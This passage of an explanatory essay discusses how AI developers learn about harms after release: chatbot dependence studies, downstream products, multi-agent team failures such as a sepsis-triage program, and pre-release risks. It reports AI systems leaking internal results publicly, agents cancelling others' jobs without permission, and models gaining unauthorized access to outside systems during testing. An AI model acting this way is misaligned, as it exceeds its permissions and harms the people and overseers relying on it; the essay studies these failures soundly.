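A small release prevents many of the cases that pile up during a long delay, but 85 must still happen before anyone notices, and they happen more slowly. They take about 11 days when all pupils use the helper and nearly three years when only 1% do. Most companies would expand the release long before then, believing it had gone well.

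The policy therefore works best when harm appears quickly, which keeps L small, and when the developer can see it, which keeps d large. People must also be able to trace the harm to the system, which the girl's parents may not be able to do.

The last condition is that somebody can undo the harm, because the formula counts cases and ignores how bad each one is. Since k is at least 1 and d is at most 1, the first term is always at least one case. Learning from that case is acceptable if it is a rude joke but not if it is an engineered pandemic.

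Undoing a release is often easier than undoing its effects. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, but that could not restore a job that someone had quit on the model's advice. During its trial, the long-running model publicly posted some research results that it was supposed to share only inside the company. OpenAI soon closed the post, but outsiders had already copied the idea. That leak did little damage, but if the model had posted a patient's medical records, nobody could have recalled those either.

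### Harms that take months

Researchers have tried to measure emotional dependence on chatbots, a typical slow harm, with experiments and with records of use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial in which 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages to ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or impersonal conversations. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

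In a four-week trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and dependence, and less time with other people. The trial can't show that heavy use caused this, because participants chose how much to chat, and lonely people may chat more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can only compare versions of ChatGPT with one another. Four weeks may also be too short for such harm to appear.

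Records of use can reveal patterns concentrated among a few users, which an A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) searched more than three million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. It found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those cues. Anthropic's study of disempowerment in Claude conversations was also large, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could see most of the effects on people's lives.

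A company could combine the two methods by keeping a random group of users on an older version and asking both groups about their lives a year later. Suppose 1% of users become dependent in a year on the old version and 1.1% on the new one. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (difference)²

where p is the average rate, here 1.05%. This gives 16 × 0.0105 × 0.9895 ÷ 0.001², or about 166,000 people in each group. ChatGPT could supply them from a tiny fraction of its users, although many would ignore the survey. The larger problem is time. OpenAI released at least five models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, so a year-long study of one model would finish after several others had replaced it. It would still be useful for decisions about features that last longer than a model, such as voice or memory.

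### Products that somebody else builds

The developer of a model often can't see how other companies' products use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that the developer often couldn't judge the danger even if it tried. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The text may look just like an honest marketing email, and the harm lies in the link and the sender's purpose. A model asked to write a persuasive message has no way to distinguish the two. They conclude that the main defenses should be outside the model, such as in email filters that inspect links.

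Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about regulation, arguing that rules for a model as a whole can rely on little more than technical features such as its size, which predict harm poorly. They want regulators to examine the chain of events behind a particular harm and strengthen safeguards outside the AI system that could stop it.

The argument is persuasive for phishing, but some harms, such as the racist deepfake of the school principal, have no later filter to catch them. Some knowledge, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, is dangerous in almost any context. Every product built on a model may also inherit its general tendencies, such as flattering people, and only the model's developer can correct them for all of those products.

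The company that sells the homework helper can see how often pupils ask about medicine. The developer has more control over how often the model answers wrongly, but it may never see a pupil's question. Neither can estimate the harm well without the other's information.

Raman and colleagues therefore recommend that companies supplying models disclose whom they supply, or at least enough for outside researchers to study the effects. They want deployers, who are closer to the users, to disclose information about those users and test for unfair results. One of their examples is speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses it to prepare transcripts, the mistakes can enter the official record and affect a judgment. The defendant may not know that a machine wrote the transcript, and the developer would probably never receive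 a complaint.

Learning from use is harder still with models that anyone can download. Users run them on their own computers, so the developer has no conversations to monitor. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies people already have. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI accepts that a decision to share a model's weights should account for how a malicious person could modify it. Preventing harm from these models depends almost entirely on testing before release, including tests of versions with their safeguards removed.

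### Harms that arise among many agents

A team of AI agents can cause harm even if each agent would have behaved well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

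The two goals were incompatible. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, for an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. The team had a manager agent, which divided the job into eight parts, and eight programmer agents, which couldn't talk to one another.

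The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did, and the gap was largest for the most capable models. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the gap was 59 percentage points, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A second task reversed this pattern for Mythos Preview. The agents built a news recommender and again had to choose between popularity and safety, because most of the popular articles were misinformation. Mythos Preview's team did only 3 points worse than its single agent, while the other four models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. A company that had tested only the news task would have expected Mythos Preview to work well in teams.

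Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program on real data, noticed the danger, or tried to fix it when they did. On the sepsis task, single agents had a 24-point advantage averaged over the five models, which shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors. This is a statistical association based on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, and it was much weaker on the news task.

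The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent that had the authority to fix anything in the project. On the sepsis task, this combination caught about 32 percentage points more cases than the ordinary team. An independent ethics lead helped in a similar way in a third set of tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals. Having agents review one another's work or use a group chat did not reliably help. The experiments used only Claude models and goals that could not all be met at once, so the size of the gap in ordinary work is unknown.

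The remedy also conflicts with another safety aim. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when work gets difficult. An agent trained to stay strictly within its task is easier to trust when it works alone, but in a team it may ignore a danger that nobody has been assigned to handle.

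Agents that serve different people have no shared goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which several users' agents compete for something limited. It compared teams of agents, one per user, against a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives each result as a percentage of the best possible, with the teams allowed to exchange messages.

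| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Limited testing time before a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honored one person's special request about twice as often as the team did. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent placing the order had been sent the request. But agents often went ahead before reading their messages, so the request was in the text the agent was working from only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. When failed runs were simply repeated with Opus 5, the agents honored the request 46% of the time, compared with 73% when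 the platform refused to complete the order until the agent had read its messages.

The other settings had different problems and needed different remedies. In the budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, several times per run. In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment or other advice instead of moving a routine visit. Firmer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's.

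These harms appear quickly, and people can often correct them by changing an order or rebooking an appointment. Tracing these harms is much harder. If 16 researchers' agents come from several companies, each company sees at most its own agent's work, and an agent that never acts leaves nothing suspicious in its records. The person whose request disappeared may blame a friend who placed the order. Whoever runs the shared calendar or budget is better placed to notice, but that may be a clinic with no AI staff.

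The comparison with a coordinator is also a little unfair, because the coordinator received every user's request, and strangers booking at the same clinic may not want to share one agent. Companies could still run simulations like these before a release, but they take a lot of computing. Running the 74 scenarios from the budget, clinic and assistant settings once with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

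### When the first case is too many

For severe or irreversible harms, companies try to learn about the risks without waiting for harm to occur, as OpenAI does in its frontier risk checks. OpenAI's 2025 statement also mentions restricting a dangerous model to trusted users, or releasing only tools the model has developed.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that even this can come too late. It compares pre-release tests of AI with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those product tests work because the main danger is to customers and begins when they get the product. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while only its developer has it. Someone might steal it, employees might secretly misuse it, or the model might act on goals that nobody intended. CBS News reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized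 access to other organizations' systems during testing in 2026.

METR also points out that training a model is much harder to reverse than releasing it through a company's own service. A company can end the risks from a model's use by taking it off the market or stopping staff from using it. But a thief could copy the trained model's file even if the company has never used the model, so some danger can remain when the share of people with access, as the formula counts it, is zero.

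METR also objects that companies developing models in secret put people at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent", so the argument about consent applies to a company that releases nothing as well as to one that releases too soon. METR still considers pre-release tests necessary, but it also wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it before staff use it widely, and secure its weights early. It wants them to publish how they will make these decisions and to protect whistleblowers.

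OpenAI has moved in this direction, for example by requiring a safety review before employees use a new model. By November 2026 it was also monitoring every internal use of its frontier models that involved tools. By then it had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he has not specified what evidence would lead it to begin or end such a period.
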